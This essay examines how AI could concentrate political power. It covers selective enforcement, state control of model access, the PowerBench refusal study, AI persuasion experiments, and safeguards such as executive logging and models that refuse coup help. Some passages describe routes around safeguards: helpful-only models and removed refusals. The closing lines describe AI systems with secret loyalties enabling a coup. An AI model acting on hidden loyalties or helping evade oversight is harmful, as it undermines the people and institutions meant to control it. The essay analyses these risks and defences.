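AI could strengthen a government's other advantages over its opponents. Forethought points out that governments often leave legal powers unused because they lack staff. With cheap AI labor, a leader could enforce obscure rules against political enemies while ignoring everyone else's violations. A tax authority could use a publicly available model to search the records of every opposition donor. Wider access to AI would do little to prevent this, because the opposition can't get the tax records. Laws on what officials may do with data would matter more.

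Replacing officials with AI would remove another check. A human tax inspector told to pursue a political target can refuse or tell a journalist, but a model trained to follow instructions might do neither.

### A state that decides who gets access

A leader could also gain an advantage by taking AI away from other people. Stead and Hobbs list seizing control of AI systems through policy, force or coercion among the fastest ways for access to become unequal. In June, the US government's interventions over Fable and GPT-5.6 Sol showed how quickly officials can restrict access.

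Officials gave security reasons in those cases, but the same procedure would work for a leader with worse motives. Controlling the list of approved customers would be enough, even without a secret model.

This power is limited because officials can't recall open-weight models and older closed models stayed available in June. If open models trail the frontier by about four to six months, opponents who lost access to the newest closed model could still use models a few months behind it. That gap probably matters little for drafting a lawsuit and much more for stopping a skilled hacker.

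Courts can also act quickly. Judge Rita Lin blocked the administration's measures against Anthropic 17 days after the company sued, which is fast for a court but would be too slow in the last two weeks of an election campaign.

Foreign governments are more exposed. If a US administration cut off model access for the agency that protects another country's power grid, that country's courts could not restore it. The administration could also use its role in reviews for Anthropic's top cybersecurity tier to favor governments it likes, though nothing public suggests it has.

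### Political advice and persuasion

Fable's filters don't cover political advice, so ordinary customers get it from the full model. Anyone who gets better advice than they do must have a newer model, more computing power or a model with its trained refusals removed.

Removing refusals helps a small group less than one might expect, because models usually don't refuse this kind of request. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) sent 24 American and Chinese models requests from users who wanted to gain power, reduce someone else's, or do both. The requests mentioned no illegal methods. On average, the models refused 23.6% of the requests to take power from another party, including 13.8% when the target was an individual and 41.3% when it was a whole society.

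Even when the user wanted to take power from a society, the models gave some help almost 60% of the time. An automated judge counted a response as a refusal only if it contained nothing significant that advanced the request. The models' average refusal rates on all requests that would shift power ranged from 1.0% to 35.1%, so a user refused by one model can try a more lenient one.

In hacking, by contrast, Anthropic's filters for ordinary customers blocked every attempt in its test of access tiers. A helpful-only model therefore gives its user a much smaller advantage in politics than in hacking, at least for lawful plans. The advantage could be larger for openly criminal plans, which Martorell and colleagues left for future work. They switched off the models' reasoning and sent only one message per conversation. Reasoning lowered refusals in a preliminary check on eight models, so customers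 may meet even fewer refusals in practice.

More computing power might eventually be a larger advantage. James Tillman, writing for Forethought in November 2026, argues that some recent models' results keep improving when they use far more computing power on a task than they normally did in training. He thinks this is easiest in fields such as mathematics and hacking, where a model can recognize small steps forward, but he expects the effect to spread as models learn to judge finer differences in quality. A rich political campaign would then gain much more from its budget than it does now.

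Access to a newer model is the advantage outsiders know least about. Developer staff can use a newer model than the one on sale, but there seems to be no good measure of how much better its political advice is.

Persuasion is easier to measure. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers from UK AISI, Oxford and other universities that first appeared in June, tested AI against people in 18,978 conversations. In most of them, a participant rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI system, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters chose the topics, were paid to prepare and could win up to £1,000.

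The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points compared with a control group, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did. None of 275 people beat the AI average when the researchers estimated each person's results separately. Later, 43 of the debaters practiced against the AI and studied what it would have said in their place, which narrowed the gap but did not close it.

The AI's speed and the length of its replies seem to explain most of its advantage. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Conversations with more factual claims were more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

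In a separate experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, those who talked to an AI gave about 21 pence more, and those who talked to professional canvassers gave about 7 pence more. The canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years.

The effect faded, however. In a follow-up five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's influence had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the researchers could no longer detect any influence from the human persuaders or any effect on donations. Participants were also paid, and half the policy conversations lasted 14 minutes or more, which is longer than most voters would spend with a campaign's chatbot.

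None of this required exclusive access. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and developers now sell stronger ones to the public. A typical conversation used roughly 2,400 output tokens, which would cost just under 10 cents at Fable 5.2's price, so the output for a million conversations would cost less than $100,000. Getting a million people to take part would be much harder and would depend partly on social media and messaging companies.

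Cheap persuasion could therefore help a small charity or a protest movement as well as a ruling party. But Hackenburg and colleagues point out that developers would gain influence even if every user had equal access, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. The reported Grok 3 instruction about Musk and Trump was a crude example of this. An instruction that made a model slightly less convincing for one side would be very hard to spot.

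### Ways to limit exclusive access

Releasing every capability to everyone would end exclusive access but also help criminals, as the cheap Firefox exploits that Epoch AI got from GLM-5.3 suggest. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar acknowledge this problem and recommend different access rules for different abilities. They would share strategic abilities widely and give hacking abilities first to the people who secure critical systems. Employees and auditors would have access to models that can do AI research. Only a few people would have access to military research abilities, and several government bodies would supervise them.

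Practice in 2026 partly matches these recommendations. The public can get strategic advice from Fable, and Project Glasswing gave defenders early access to hacking capabilities. Oversight matches less well. The paper recommends that several independent parties monitor how people use dangerous capabilities, including defenders, who could exploit a flaw instead of repairing it. But for Glasswing, Anthropic chose the members and kept the records.

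Forethought recommends telling legislators from every major party about dangerous capabilities, and giving representatives of both the executive and the legislature access to the capabilities themselves. No legislature appears to have its own access to a model like Mythos, so the US House members who questioned the Fable suspension in June could only write to the commerce secretary.

A committee with technical staff, an account and a budget could have run its own test of Anthropic's claim that much weaker models could write the same exploit code as Fable. This need not cost much. AISI's ten attempts at its main hacking test of Mythos Preview would have cost at least $25,000 at list prices. A court could appoint an expert to test the claim.

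A partisan employee could leak a dangerous result or use the model against the other party. Joint accounts that staff from both parties can inspect would reduce that risk, but they wouldn't help much in a country where one party controls the whole legislature.

**Logging that applies to executives.** Forethought recommends that companies log internal use and review it over long periods, because a plot may be visible only across many sessions. Access to versions without safeguards would go through systems that record every request or require several people's approval. Forethought wants these measures to hold against even the most senior insiders, and suggests testing them by having a designated team pose as a senior insider and try to get an unrestricted model without being caught.

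A log is a weak check if the chief executive can delete it, so an outside body would have to hold a copy, or at least a record of which model version each person used, how much computing power they consumed and who approved the use. That record would reveal fewer secrets than the prompts do, though competitors would still want to see it. The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised could do this work if their terms allow them to examine executives' use of the models.

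**Models that refuse to help.** Martorell and colleagues cite Anthropic's commitment that its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately. Forethought would go further and train models to obey the law, refuse to help get around a company's security, and alert independent people if someone asks for help with a coup. The PowerBench results suggest that models already have some sensitivity to power grabs. They refused these requests more often than their refusal rates for gaining power and for taking it away would together predict. But they refused only 23.6% of the time, which is far from reliable, and many steps toward a takeover look like ordinary lobbying.

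An executive could avoid these refusals by using a helpful-only model, so Forethought also suggests that companies consider not training such models. Without one, a company would find it harder to measure what a model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards. Keeping one but strictly logging its use seems a better compromise.

The paper also relied on contracts, arguing that a developer's terms of service would be hard for a leader to remove because governments couldn't change them on their own. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic is a serious problem for that argument. When Anthropic insisted on its limits, the department cut it off and relied on other suppliers. A federal appeals court also accepted that the department could treat Claude's possible refusals as a risk.

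To obstruct a coup, a model would have to make such refusals, since a leader who gave an illegal order would insist it was legal. A model that refused only obviously unlawful orders might satisfy both the Pentagon and Forethought in normal times. In a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court disagree about the law, it isn't clear whom the model should obey.

An army's AI systems may not prevent a coup just by refusing to join it. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that a plotter could succeed with the secret loyalty of 10% of the systems if the other 90% responded to the confusion by doing nothing.
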